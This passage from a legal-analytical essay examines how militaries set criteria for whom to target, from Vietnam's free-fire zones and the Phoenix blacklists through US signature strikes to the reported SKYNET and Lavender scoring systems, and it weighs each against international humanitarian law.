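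A warning makes presence in a zone better evidence that a person is a fighter, though often not good enough. Suppose the upper Harl valley holds 400 farmers and 20 rocket crewmen, so fewer than one in twenty people there are fighters. The army drops leaflets, and 95 per cent of the farmers leave within three days. Twenty farmers and twenty crewmen remain, so a person in the zone is now as likely to be a farmer as a fighter. The farmers who remain are likely to be the old, the sick and those with animals to feed, and a few who left will come back for the harvest.

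Nobody has a reliable count of the civilians who died in the free-fire zones. A US Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy put civilian deaths in South Vietnam at more than 400,000, but that figure covers the whole war and every cause.

### What the law now says about zones

Article 51(5)(a) of AP I, agreed in 1977, bans area bombing of this kind. An attacker may not treat several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective and bombard the whole area. For example, if five factories in a town are separate military objectives, the attacker must treat them as five targets, and the houses between them are not part of any target.

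It is less clear how far apart the factories must be. At the negotiations, the American delegate said that the distance had to be at least large enough for an attacker to strike each objective separately. Taken alone, that test would favour the least accurate attackers, since a bomber force that can only hit cities could never strike the factories separately. Another part of the article addresses this by banning attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, describes this wider ban as covering weapons that cannot be aimed, weapons whose effects cannot be controlled, and attacks that were not aimed. Most weapons are lawful in themselves, because an army could use them lawfully against a barracks in an empty desert.

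An area such as a mountain pass can be a lawful target because of its location, as Britain declared on joining Additional Protocol I. A civilian in the area, such as a shepherd, does not become a target, and their likely death still counts in the proportionality assessment.

From August 1994, Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. The city's defenders had troops and weapons in many districts, and the defence argued that the districts were therefore not civilian areas. In 2009 the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to infer lawfulness from the character of a zone and considered instead whether the people and objects attacked were civilian. It upheld most of his convictions and cut his sentence from 33 years to 29.

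AP I requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, but civilians who stay after a warning keep their status and protection. American doctrine still uses the term "free-fire area", but only for an area where friendly units may fire without coordinating with the headquarters that set it up. Each unit must still establish what it is firing at.

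### The Phoenix blacklists

A list of names applies a criterion if a rule decides who goes on it, even though each entry, unlike a free-fire zone, concerns one person. The rule can be wrong even when it is applied correctly to every name. Target lists in current NATO doctrine also depend on the rules for adding targets to them.

Phoenix was a South Vietnamese programme that the CIA and the US military helped to run from 1967 or 1968 until 1972. It was aimed at the "Viet Cong infrastructure", which meant the party officials, tax collectors, recruiters and couriers who kept the insurgency going, more than its soldiers. District offices pooled reports from police, troops and informers and drew up blacklists. They sorted suspects into three categories:

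- A, for leaders and party members
- B, for people in other responsible posts
- C, for the rank and file

The guidance called for three separate reports before an office treated someone as a confirmed member. In 1969 the country also had a quota of 1,800 "neutralisations" a month, meaning people killed, captured or persuaded to defect. The official total for that year was 19,534, including about 6,200 people killed.

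William Colby, who ran the American side of the pacification effort and later headed the CIA, told Congress in 1971 that the programme had killed 20,587 people since 1968. He denied that it was an assassination programme. He said that most of the dead had been killed in ordinary fighting, that prisoners who could give information were more useful alive, and that written instructions forbade American staff to take part in assassinations. When a congressman asked whether the Americans could be certain of telling a member of the infrastructure from a loyal citizen, Colby said he was not certain.

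Critics objected mainly to the quota and the informers. An official who needed forty names by the end of the month had a reason to accept thin reports, and an informer might supply one to get rid of someone he owed money. Colby's defence that people died in ordinary fighting is also weaker than he made it sound. If a patrol killed ten people in an ambush and the district office then found four of them on its blacklist, the list had played no part in the decision to shoot.

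Even an accurate blacklist would have been a poor guide to whom a force could lawfully kill. Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* sets out the ICRC's view that people with only political or administrative functions in an armed group remain civilians. A courier who carried orders for an attack might have been directly participating in hostilities, but a village tax collector was not. South Vietnam could arrest and try the tax collector under its own law. The criterion was therefore reasonable for a police file, but soldiers used the same file.

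### The Afghanistan list

In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force and American special forces worked from a "joint prioritised effects list" of people to kill or capture. Its length varied. A US Senate committee report of August 2009, which listed it under a slightly different name, counted 367 people, about 50 of them drug traffickers with links to the insurgency. The Guardian reported more than 2,000 in 2010, and documents that Der Spiegel published in 2014 mentioned up to 750. According to the Senate report, adding a name required two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence.

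Listing an insurgent commander by name is close to assessing him individually. A commander of fighters is a lawful target on any view, and current intelligence can confirm that the named person still holds that role. The case for listing traffickers was weaker because they were listed largely on the basis of money, which is open to the same objection as the class of war-sustaining objects.

In January 2009, NATO's top commander, the American general John Craddock, tried to go further. Der Spiegel reported guidance from Craddock that troops no longer needed evidence that each trafficker or drug facility was a military objective. This guidance plainly dropped individual assessment. Two of the generals who received it, one German and one American, objected that it was unlawful, and NATO afterwards kept the requirement of a link to the insurgency.

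A force could also make mistakes when applying the list. On 2 September 2010 an American air strike in Takhar province killed ten people in an election convoy. The US military said that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, investigated and concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who was campaigning for a relative. The Americans had been tracking a telephone and had apparently treated two men as the same person. Michael Semple, a researcher on the Taliban, later met the real Amin alive in Pakistan. The military maintained that it had hit the right man. If Clark is right, the rule for adding people to the list was sound, but the military misidentified the man it killed.

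### The participants in the attacks of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Crissy (2026) recounts in *Israel's Gaza revenge list* that within two weeks the security service Shin Bet had set up a command centre called NILI to track down and kill every Hamas operative who had taken part and returned to Gaza. It works closely with the Israeli military, the IDF.

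The rule for adding someone to the list concerns past conduct. Current and former security officials told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima) that the forces target a man for killing if they find at least two pieces of evidence that he took part in crimes during the attacks. Agents run the attackers' own videos through facial recognition, listen to intercepted calls, check telephone location data and question detainees. One target was the man who drove a tractor through the border fence. An air strike killed him nearly two years later as he walked along a street in Gaza.

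The criteria have also widened. Israel National News' *Inside Israel's endless manhunt for the October 7th terrorists* (2026) reports that the list came to include Hamas members who held, abused or "encountered" hostages. Jewish News' *Israel reveals secret unit hunting down every 7 October terrorist* adds people who took part in the staged ceremonies at which Hamas released hostages. It reports that 2,800 people on the list had been killed by August 2026, about 1,200 of them during the attack itself. In July, JNS relayed a count of 2,561, with roughly a thousand killed in the first week. By either count, about 1,600 died later. There is no published figure for how many of those were still fighters.

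That matters because some of the attackers belonged to no armed group. In the 2024 opinion piece *The IDF advocate general is protecting ‘civilians’*, Taub puts their number at 1,250, of whom 700 were dead by then and some 450 were alive and identified.

In June 2024, Israel's Channel 12 reported that the IDF's top lawyer had ruled out killing participants of this kind. The Jerusalem Post summarised the reasoning: in war, a force may deliberately kill only members of a fighting force. According to Israel National News, the lawyers regarded targeted killing as prevention, not punishment, so a civilian outside that force could not be killed in revenge. The IDF spokesperson answered that the policy was to act against all participants "regardless of their membership in a terrorist organization", through an orderly process that complied with international law. The spokesperson added that the IDF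 knew of no case in which it could have attacked a participant but had not. The spokesperson did not explain in either statement what would make a participant who belonged to no group a lawful target months later.

The lawyers' reported view is correct, and Just Security reaches the same conclusion in more detail. A person who participated in hostilities in the past can be targeted now only if they are a current member of an organised armed group or are directly participating again. Past participation can be evidence of either, but it is not itself a ground for attack. The Israeli Supreme Court's *Targeted Killings* judgment also distinguishes a civilian who took part once and then cut the connection, whom the army should not attack, from one who is only resting between attacks.

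Taub argues that killing the participants is more than revenge because it maintains Israel's deterrence, and that it is absurd to treat men who invaded a country alongside combat units as protected civilians. The complaint has some force as a matter of justice but fails as a legal argument. The law lets Israel arrest and try these men, as it is preparing to do with hundreds of detainees, and deterrence in general is too diffuse to count as a concrete and direct military advantage.

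Israel's better defence is that it uses the list to set priorities among people it could lawfully attack anyway. Since the ceasefire of October 2025, it has said that it kills people on the list who pose a threat, such as by approaching the front line or planning an attack. An officer in the IDF's Southern Command told Crissy that the aim was to disrupt Hamas's rebuilding. Rachel VanLandingham, a former US Air Force lawyer, told the Wall Street Journal that nothing is inherently wrong with prioritising names on a target list "as long as they're belligerents". On that account, an active Hamas platoon commander is a lawful target, and it makes no legal difference that taking part in the massacre moved the commander up the list.

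Some of the reporting is hard to reconcile with this. A security official told the Journal that Shin Bet gave priority to targets whose deaths could console families. That is a lawful way to order a list of fighters, but it doesn't justify adding someone to the list. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said of those who led the massacre that "they are all marked for death, everywhere". Having met a hostage or stood on a stage at a release ceremony is weak evidence that someone is fighting now. Many of the strikes were probably lawful, because many of the men were still in Hamas's armed wing. Whether it was lawful to strike a man like the tractor driver depends on what he was doing two years after the massacre, and the published accounts describe only what he did that morning.

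### Criteria that fail even when nobody makes a mistake

One way to tell a bad criterion from a badly applied one is to imagine the criterion applied perfectly, with accurate bombs, honest informers and no confusion over names.

| Criterion | Whom or what it would still wrongly hit | What went wrong in applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up areas of German cities | Homes and the people in them | Crews often missed the aiming point, which mattered less when the aiming point was a town centre |
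| Presence in a free-fire zone | Civilians who stayed or came back | Units treated clearance to fire as proof that everyone inside was an enemy |
| Phoenix blacklist | Officials and tax collectors with no part in the fighting | Quotas and grudges produced false names |
| Afghanistan list | Traffickers whose only link to the war was money | A strike apparently confused two men |
| Participation on 7 October | Participants who no longer fight | Outsiders cannot tell, because Israel has not published the evidence |

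Free-fire zones fit both categories. The written rule dealt with clearance to fire and left the duty to distinguish civilians in place, so troops misused it when they presumed that anyone who stayed was an enemy. But a headquarters that keeps issuing a rule when it knows how its troops read it has in effect adopted their reading.

Better intelligence would have helped with the Phoenix informers and the Takhar telephone, but not with the tax collector, whom the office had identified correctly. The two most recent lists are easier to fix than the others, because somebody could check before each strike whether current evidence shows that the person is still a fighter, and call off the strike if it doesn't. That check would not have fixed the 1942 directive, because the crews over Lübeck had found exactly the target it specified.

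## US signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The target lists in Afghanistan and Gaza named individuals. In a signature strike, the attackers target people without knowing who they are, because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with fighters, such as loading explosives or training at a camp. In a personality strike, the attackers target a particular person they have already identified and built a case against.

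A personality strike therefore starts from a file. In a signature strike, the people watching the drone's video are in much the same position as the Harl crew that meets an unexpected lorry. Their task is harder than checking whether a lorry carries a launcher, because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer.

### From known leaders to unknown men

The CIA began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004, at first against a few known leaders. Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism researcher, told the US Senate in 2013 that the number of strikes rose from 36 in 2008 to 54 in 2009 and a record 122 in 2010, then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012.

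Looser criteria were one reason for the rise in strikes. The earliest entry in the list of reported signatures in ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* is from February 2008, when American and Pakistani officials told The New York Times about strikes on convoys that resembled those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. The head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre had pressed the agency's director, Michael Hayden, for a campaign against al-Qaeda "at a pace they could not absorb", according to a Washington Post account that the blog emptywheel quotes. Salon's *Do what we want in Afghanistan* (2015) identifies other causes, including Pakistan's requests for help against its own Taliban insurgents and the agents the CIA had recruited among the tribes.

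Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers whom the CIA could have identified beforehand. It also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If that is true, it is a serious argument for the practice, because the CIA was finding the men it wanted by attacking the kinds of place where they gathered, but it does not show that the men near them were fighters.

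Barack Obama first heard about signature strikes in a briefing around the time he took office. *Daniel Klaidman's Revelations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a journalist's account in which John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer, left the meeting expecting the new president to keep the programme, which he did. Newsweek, drawing on the same reporting, describes a tense exchange between Obama and Hayden over how the CIA vetted its targets.

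In the spring of 2012, the administration extended a narrower version of signature strikes to Yemen. According to Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013), officials called these attacks "Terror Attack Disruption Strikes" and said the strikes required evidence of a threat to the United States or its interests. In the ProPublica list, one official gave the example of intelligence that someone had fitted out a truck to attack the American embassy in Sanaa. Officials also said they did not target low-level fighters in Yemen's civil conflict, although outside experts thought some strikes had targeted them.

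### Who approved the patterns

Outsiders know little about who wrote these patterns or who approved them. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, but only the riskier ones in Pakistan, about a third of the total. The CIA decided on the rest itself. Newspapers also disagreed about who had asked for the wider power in Yemen. The Wall Street Journal reported that both the CIA and the military's special operations command had, while the Washington Post reported that the military had not (emptywheel, *Obama's Signature*, 2012).

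More is public about legal review for named people. Rizzo said in a 2011 interview that CIA lawyers wrote a memo of a few pages on each person the agency proposed to kill, and that senior lawyers sometimes sent one back because the evidence was thin. There seems to be no comparable account of a lawyer reviewing a pattern such as "armed men driving towards the Afghan border". A lawyer may well have done so, but one who cleared that pattern might never have seen the individual cases, like the adviser in Harl.

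### The policy of May 2013

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which the government released three years later after a lawsuit, covered strikes outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", a phrase that by 2016 meant Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Every campaign needed an operational plan reviewed by the general counsel of the agency conducting it and approved by the president. After that, the procedure depended on whether the agency knew who the target was.

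| | Named person | Unnamed target |
|---|---|---|
| What officials outside the agency see | A profile of the person, noting gaps and contradictions in the intelligence | The "types of targets that would qualify" under the plan |
| Required legal review | The agency's general counsel reviews each nomination and consults other government lawyers | The general counsel reviews the plan |
| Who approves the target | The head of the agency if the other departments agree; otherwise the president | The agency, through its own internal process |
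| Certainty required | Near certainty that this person is present | Near certainty that a lawful target is present |

For unnamed targets, the president approved types of target rather than each target, and the agency decided whether a particular truck or group of men belonged to one of those types. The plan had to describe how the agency would make that decision and explain why strikes on unnamed targets were necessary. The agency's lawyers may also have examined every target, but the public text does not require it.

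Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture* notes that the policy's examples of unnamed targets include objects such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, which are about as easy to approve by type as rocket launchers.

The policy also required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. This was stricter than the "reasonable certainty" that American doctrine normally requires, but its effect depended on what officials had to be nearly certain of. They could be nearly certain that four men were training with rifles and still be wrong about what the training meant. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) criticized the document for giving no new insight into what kind of intelligence a decision to kill required. The policy also did not count anyone "targetable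 as part of a belligerent party" as a non-combatant. If officials wrongly put a farmer in that category, they could kill him and believe that they had met both standards.

### Later changes

The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" but still required "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed. Just Security argued in response that the law itself can require something close to certainty when commanders have days to decide, plenty of surveillance and no troops in danger. Many drone strikes meet these conditions. The legal duty to take feasible precautions remains even if a president withdraws the policy.

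In 2022, the Biden administration nearly ended signature strikes outside conventional war zones. Its policy required the president to approve each target by name. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* concluded that a pattern of suspicious activity was therefore no longer enough to justify a strike. The president could waive the requirement, according to CNN.

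That lasted until February 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and, according to CBS News, widened the range of people they could attack. Hegseth replied "Correct" to the report on social media. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said White House involvement had made the military too slow against fleeting targets. These accounts do not establish whether commanders may again attack people based on behaviour alone. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) describes reports of renewed drone strikes in Yemen that American officials deny, so outsiders cannot tell which criteria the attackers used.

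### Heller's sorting of the signatures

The standard legal analysis of these patterns is Kevin Jon Heller's article *One Hell of a Killing Machine*. For each strike, Heller asks whether the pattern would make a person who showed it a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that the person showed it (UCLA International Institute, 2013, reporting a lecture on the article). A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes.

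Heller collected 14 signatures from press reports and applied the first question to them:

| Answer | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Inadequate | Being a military-aged man in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men travelling by truck in territory that al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such territory |
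| Possibly adequate | Armed men travelling towards the fighting; running a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorism; rest areas |

Suppose a drone follows a truck from a bomb workshop to fighters who are attacking a base across the border. Explosives are military objectives, so the drone's operators may lawfully destroy the truck. Taking ammunition to people during a fight is direct participation in hostilities, even on the ICRC's narrow reading, so the driver is a lawful target for the length of the trip. If the truck were going to a distant depot instead, the ICRC would probably regard a civilian driver as still protected, and the operators would have to count the driver's likely death in the proportionality assessment. In both cases, the signature is adequate for attacking the truck. Heller's second question still applies, because sacks of explosive look much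 like sacks of fertiliser.

Being a military-aged man in a strike area is not a legal ground for killing someone, even if the attackers are certain of his age and know that the district is full of militants. Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, told the Daily Beast in 2012 that the definition in use was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He added that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting".

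Attending a suspected camp falls between these. An actual al-Qaeda camp is a military objective, but the people in it are harder to classify. The ICRC accepts that someone whom a group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight for it continuously can be a target even before their first attack. But someone who takes a course and goes home is more like a reservist, and Heller would want evidence that the training was for a specific operation, or that the trainee had fought before.

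A suspected training camp may not be a camp at all. ProPublica repeats a joke in the US government that when the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thought it had found a terrorist training camp. Kebriaei writes in *A Response to Jeh Johnson* that on 17 December 2009 an American cruise missile meant for an alleged camp in southern Yemen killed 41 members of two families, about half of them children. A Yemeni parliamentary committee blamed errors in the coordinates. It is unclear whether this was a signature strike, because the attackers may also have been after a known man, but a sound criterion for camps would not have protected the families in either case.

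Heller had to rely on phrases that mostly anonymous officials gave to reporters, which is the one real weakness of the classification. "Armed men in trucks" may have been shorthand for armed men in trucks whom informants had named and whose calls the CIA had monitored for a week. Officials did tell reporters that they relied on days of surveillance and several kinds of source. If the phrases were shorthand, the real criteria were better than the list suggests, but they could also have been worse.

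### Three strikes

On 17 March 2011, a drone attacked a large gathering of men at Datta Khel in North Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas. American officials insisted that the dead were militants. Pakistan's army chief condemned the strike as an attack on peaceful citizens, and local people said that elders had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, bases its account partly on interviews with survivors and relatives. The Associated Press counted 38 civilians and tribal police and four Taliban among the dead, after its reporter spoke to villagers about ten of the deadliest recent strikes.

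Relatives have reasons to call the dead civilians, but the villagers the AP interviewed also said that most of the people killed across the ten strikes were militants, which makes their account of this strike more believable. A few Taliban at a tribal meeting would not be surprising where the Taliban were a local power. If some were there, the others would count as people who "consort with known militants", one of the signatures that Heller finds inadequate. The strike led to a White House debate about whether signature strikes were worth the diplomatic risks.

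The second case, in Yemen, shows that the identity of the dead can be disputed even when the target is named. On 12 December 2013, seven months after Obama issued the new policy, a drone fired four missiles at a convoy of 11 vehicles near the town of Rada. Human Rights Watch interviewed survivors and relatives and found that the convoy was a wedding procession. It counted at least 12 dead and 15 wounded, and concluded that some of the dead, and perhaps all, were civilians. American officials told the Associated Press that the target, an al-Qaeda leader named Shawqi al-Badani, had escaped, and that internal reviews had found that only al-Qaeda members were killed.

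If al-Badani was the target, this was a personality strike with respect to him. But most of the dead were other men, whom the attackers presumably counted as fighters because of who they were with. Wedding processions in that part of Yemen also look like lines of vehicles full of armed men.

In January 2015, the CIA attacked a compound in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House acknowledged that the operation had targeted an al-Qaeda compound, not specific individuals. Officials had watched the compound for hundreds of hours and seen no sign of civilians. According to The New York Times, the first indication of a mistake came when people pulled six bodies from the rubble, two more than the CIA had expected.

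The CIA was right that al-Qaeda was using the compound. One of the dead was Ahmed Farouq, an American who had become a leader of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, though the CIA had not known he was there. The signature therefore worked as its defenders said it would, and it was adequate on Heller's first question. But the CIA was wrong to be nearly certain that no non-combatants were inside, since al-Qaeda had good reason to keep its hostages out of sight. Scott Englund, a security researcher, argued that signature strikes make it hard for the United States to claim that it strictly follows the law. This strike is stronger evidence for caution about what hours of overhead video can show than for his argument.

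### Why the counts differ

In July 2016, the US government reported that it had carried out 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and that these had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London that tracked the strikes, estimated that they had killed between 380 and 801 civilians in the same period. The Intercept (2018) gives the Bureau's running total for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2001 as 4,100 to 6,200 people killed, including an estimated 600 to 1,250 civilians.

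The government and the trackers use different evidence to count civilian deaths. The government has drone video, intercepted calls and reports from informants, but its staff almost never visited the site or spoke to the families. In 2016 it argued that militants spread false stories about civilian deaths. The trackers rely mainly on press reports, which often quote unnamed Pakistani officials, and few reporters could get into the tribal areas. Even trackers who read much the same newspapers disagree. Columbia Law School's human rights clinic reviewed the reports on 2011 strikes in Pakistan and counted between 72 and 155 civilian deaths. The New America Foundation, another tracker, had counted between three and nine.

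The two sides also disagree about who is a civilian. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that Obama had embraced a counting method that in effect treated all military-aged males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* gives officials' reasoning that people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative "are probably up to no good". In its 2016 release, the government denied that it counted every military-aged male in a strike zone as a combatant.

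The official method of counting the dead is partly circular, whichever version is right. If officials attack a group because its behaviour marks its members as fighters, and then use the same test to classify the dead, the count will show very few mistakes however bad the test is. After Datta Khel, the two sides could agree on the number of deaths while one recorded about forty dead militants and the other recorded four. Only information that was not used to choose the target, such as a dead person's name, employer or grave, can show whether the signature correctly identified fighters.

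In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that American operations worldwide had killed 153 civilians in 2025. That total excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Zahn argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that it also omits dozens of other victims.

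### The American defence and its critics

Nobody in the Obama administration had publicly defended signature strikes as such when ProPublica compiled its list. But a defence is easy to assemble from what officials said about drone strikes in general. It has four premises:

1. The United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies, which are organised armed groups.
2. In an armed conflict, a force may attack members of such a group because of their membership.
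3. The law does not require the attacker to know their names.
4. Behaviour can be good evidence of membership.

*Drone Strikes* (Groves 2013), a Heritage Foundation paper, relies on the first two. The US Supreme Court accepted in 2006 that the rules for wars against armed groups applied to the fight with al-Qaeda. Critics reply that such a conflict requires sustained fighting with a particular organised group, and that firing a few missiles a year into a remote province, against a shifting set of "associated forces", does not meet that requirement. Their argument is stronger for Yemen in 2009 than in 2012, when the Yemeni government was fighting al-Qaeda's local branch with American help. It is also stronger there than for the Pakistani districts from which fighters crossed into Afghanistan.

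If there was no armed conflict, human rights law applied instead, and Heller concludes that most signature strikes would then be unlawful. Heller argues that self-defence or Pakistan's consent can excuse the violation of Pakistan's territory, but that the attacker still needs a separate legal ground for killing the person there.

The second premise concerns the old dispute over whether every member of an armed group is a target or only those with a continuous combat function. This matters more for signature strikes than for others, since drone footage can show that a man sleeps at a fighters' house but not what he does for them. "Facilitating" is the worst signature in this respect because it could describe either someone who brings ammunition during a battle, whom a force may attack, or someone who brings food, whom it may not.

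The third premise is correct. No rule of IHL requires an attacker to know a target's name, and armies could not fight if one did. But the premise leaves out the practical uses of names. Analysts can use them to check one source against another, and others can use them to discover afterwards that the attackers killed the wrong man, as the researcher in the Takhar case did. The 2013 policy also required every target to pose "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". It is hard to see how officials could judge that about an unknown man with a rifle in Waziristan. In Pakistan they apparently did not have to, since The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly waived the requirement there.

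Most of the argument is about the fourth premise. CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank, objects that it is difficult to tell whether someone even works for a hostile group without several types of intelligence gathered over a long period. Heller adds that the CIA was unlikely to devote such resources to low-level fighters, who made up most of the dead, and that it had the fewest informants where it used the vaguest signatures. The United States also experimented with scoring phone users by machine. This lets analysts take more behaviour into account, but it does not increase the number of people whose loyalties anyone has checked.

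Defenders can fairly answer critics who call signature strikes new by pointing out that conventional war has always involved killing unnamed people based on their appearance. An artillery observer who sees a column of men in enemy uniform does not ask who they are, and nobody thinks the observer should. If al-Qaeda's fighters refuse to wear uniforms, they are responsible for being hard to tell from farmers, and it would be odd if that gave them immunity.

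A uniform works well as a signature because the enemy chooses to display it and civilians can easily avoid it. Civilians in Waziristan or southern Yemen could not avoid owning rifles, travelling in convoy or meeting their elders, because that was how people lived there. Suppose a district has 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters, and that 95 per cent of the fighters and 80 per cent of the other men carry rifles. A man with a rifle then has about a one in 84 chance of being a fighter, compared with one in 100 for a man picked at random. Carrying a rifle would therefore be weak evidence that a man is a fighter, even if the fighters are to blame for the confusion.

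Other patterns distinguish fighters from civilians much better. If ten fighters and one quarryman load explosives onto trucks in that district in an average week, ten in every eleven people who match the pattern are fighters, and a phone call to the quarry may identify the quarryman. An official asked to approve a signature could therefore start by asking how many civilians in the district would match it in an ordinary week. For "armed men in a convoy" in rural Yemen, that number would have depended on how many weddings took place, because armed men also travel in convoys to weddings there.

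## Score thresholds in reported Israeli targeting systems

An official who approves a signature such as "armed men in a convoy" can at least picture who would match it. A scoring program can combine hundreds of patterns, most of them weak evidence alone, and rank a whole population by the result. Someone then chooses a score threshold, and everyone above it becomes a candidate target. Lowering the threshold can add thousands of people to the list before anyone has reviewed them.

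Most public information about such lists comes from Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023, and the Israeli military disputes the most important parts of it.

### How a score becomes a list

The makers of a scoring program start with people they already believe to be fighters. The program compares the recorded behaviour of these suspected fighters with everyone else's, finds features that are more common among the suspects, and rates the rest of the population by how closely they match. In a 2024 question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch says it thinks the Israeli military uses a version called positive-unlabelled learning. The training data for this version includes people labelled "militant" but nobody labelled "civilian", so the program never learns from a confirmed non-fighter.

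In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, gave examples of incriminating features, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Suppose a much cruder program gives 40 points for sharing a chat group with a known fighter, 25 for a new phone in the past six months, 20 for a new address and 15 for calling a fighter's number, with a cut-off of 80. A plumber whose neighbours' chat group includes a fighter scores 40. If a bomb then destroys his flat and phone, and he replaces the phone and moves in with a cousin, his score rises to 85, which is above the cut-off.

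A real program would learn its weights from data, and its makers could retrain it on wartime behaviour. If they didn't, civilians' scores would tend to rise as the war went on.

Any score threshold will misclassify some people. A higher threshold misses more of the people sought, while a lower one picks out more of the wrong people. Andersin (2025) explains this trade-off for facial recognition in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, and it applies equally to targeting scores. Statistics can describe the trade-off, but someone has to decide how many people wrongly identified are acceptable for each fighter found.

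### The NSA's search for couriers

Some of the most detailed published error rates for a program of this kind come from leaked slides by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides, titled *SKYNET*, describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The analysts knew of seven phones that they believed couriers used, and had about 55 million phone identifiers to search. They trained the program on six of the seven phones and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from a random sample of Pakistani phones. They did this seven times, leaving out a different phone each time.

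These are the false-alarm rates they found when the program was allowed to miss half of the couriers:

| What the program used | Other phones wrongly flagged | The same rate across 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average known courier | 20% | 11 million |
| A better algorithm, trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| The better algorithm, with extra phones taken from intelligence reports about couriers | 0.008% | 4,400 |

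Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated the figure of 99,000. Even at the best false-positive rate, eight in 100,000, the program would produce a very poor list. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, it would find 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about one name in ninety would be a courier's.

The program was quite good at choosing whom to monitor, though. Of its 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 belonged to people the NSA had already selected for surveillance, whereas a random choice would have produced fewer than one. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* doubted the claim in its title, and the slides don't connect any score with a strike. It also quoted Jim Treinen, a security researcher, who warned that such a small training set could make the results look too good.

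### What the officers said about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. The Israel-based magazines +972 and Local Call published the investigation in April 2024.

According to the officers, the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after staff had built a case against each one. After the attacks of 7 October, it decided to extend these bombings to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank. But a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and didn't know who they were. Lavender was supposed to find them by rating almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

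B. said that on days when the officers ran short of people with high enough ratings, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept shouting for more targets. The program marked 37,000 people "at its peak", which is the number of potential targets at one setting of the program, not the number of people attacked.

By this account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave general approval for officers to act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Before an attack on a suspected junior militant, an officer only had to confirm that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. Officers also had to consider expected civilian deaths,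 but reportedly against limits the army had set in advance.

In Harl, the adviser settled the class question by deciding that the army could attack rocket launchers. Here, the equivalent was deciding that every member of the armed wing was a target, which fits Israel's long-held reading of the law. The sample addressed the features question, whether people with high scores were members. That left 20 seconds for the individual question, whether this particular person was a fighter, and hearing a man's voice is not evidence that he is one.

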